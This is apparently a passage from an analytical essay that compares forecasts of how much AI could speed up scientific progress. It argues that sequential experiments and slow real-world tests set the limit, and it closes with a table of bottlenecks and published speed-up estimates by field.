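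They also assume that AI won't match human judgement across all scientific tasks for about ten years. AI may get there sooner, but their point about testing doesn't depend on this assumption.

### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times the usual speed. In the same essay, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. This looks inconsistent at first, since both would require at least 100 times the usual speed.

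The larger forecast makes sense if the delay comes from experiments that have to follow one another. Suppose a century of biology consists of many separate lines of research, and the longest needs six experiments in a row that each take a year. With enough laboratories, AI could run all the lines at once, and perhaps ten times as many, but it couldn't finish the longest in less than six years. The forecast therefore works only if most of the extra progress comes from additional lines of research rather than longer ones. If each discovery raises questions that nobody could have asked before, the lines will get longer too.

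In his essay on biological progress, McCarty accepts the ten-year forecast only if biologists run experiments much faster and collect better data. Amodei expects AI to bring about much of this itself, so the two mainly disagree about how much of the work has to come first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, extends the forecast from biology to technology in general and argues that a century of progress in a decade is likely enough to prepare for. It combines cognitive work C and physical inputs P into a total research effort of

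C^0.7 × P^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. In Forethought's formula, if AI raised cognitive work a thousandfold and physical inputs stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold, before any allowance for duplicated work. Benjamin Jones uses nearly the same labour share, but with his θ of −1, even unlimited cognitive work would make progress only about 11 times faster. The difference comes almost entirely from the choice of formula, because Forethought's has a ρ of zero and therefore no cap.

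Forethought says that if research effort takes a few years to produce results, this would delay the start of the rapid decade but wouldn't cancel it. That is correct if the delay happens once. For example, if every new drug takes five years to test and companies test thousands at the same time, results start arriving five years late and then keep coming at the new speed. But if each step needs the result of the one before, the delay happens at every step.

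Some optimistic forecasts are about design alone, even if they sound broader. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing one drug takes ten years on average and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Human trials and approval take about ten years, and faster design would not shorten them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, give a slower forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. One reason is that people can learn some things only by using a technology in the real world, and have to do so slowly where mistakes could hurt someone, as with driverless cars. But much of the delay they describe is adoption, such as the time companies take to reorganise their work, so they could be right about the economy even if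 Amodei is right about the speed of biological discovery.

Some of the lowest forecasts of AI's economic effects leave out changes to how science is done. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. As Agrawal and colleagues note, he didn't include these changes because he thought large ones were unlikely in that time.

### Estimates by field

Few people have published figures for how much AI speeds up research in a particular field, and those figures don't all measure the same thing. In the table, the figures for software and materials come from measurements, the one for AI research comes from a model, and the others are forecasts or guesses. A forecast for a whole field covers more than the field's slowest test. A cell is blank where there seems to be no published figure.

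| Field | Slowest test | What could shorten it | Published speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Expert review of a long proof, up to years | Proofs that Lean can check | |
| Software | Waiting for faults that appear only in use, up to months | Trying new versions on many computers; formal proofs | 1.3 times as many releases (Demirer and colleagues) |
| AI research | Training the largest models, up to months | Learning from smaller models; more efficient algorithms | From almost none to no cap (Whitfill and Wu) |
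| Materials | Heating a sample, a week or more | Ingredients that react faster; better choice of experiments | 1.3 to 100 times fewer experiments (Adesiji and colleagues) |
| Biology | Letting mice grow old, about two years | Early signs of disease; cell cultures that can replace animals | 10 times (Amodei) |
| Particle physics | Building a new collider, a decade or more | Better analysis of existing data; faster construction | |
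| Astronomy | Waiting for a supernova in the Milky Way, about 60 years on average | Detectors that can reach other galaxies | |
| Aviation | Testing prototypes and certifying an airliner, over a year | Simulators checked against more flights | 1.4 times (Duraisamy) |
| Driverless cars | Comparing death rates, about eight years at Waymo's present mileage | More cars on the road | |
| Economics | Following children until they earn a living, about 20 years | Natural experiments in old records | |
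| Medicine | Counting fractures, heart attacks or deaths, three years or more | Reliable surrogates; faster recruitment; stronger drugs | 1.5 times (Narasimhan) to 10 times (Amodei) |
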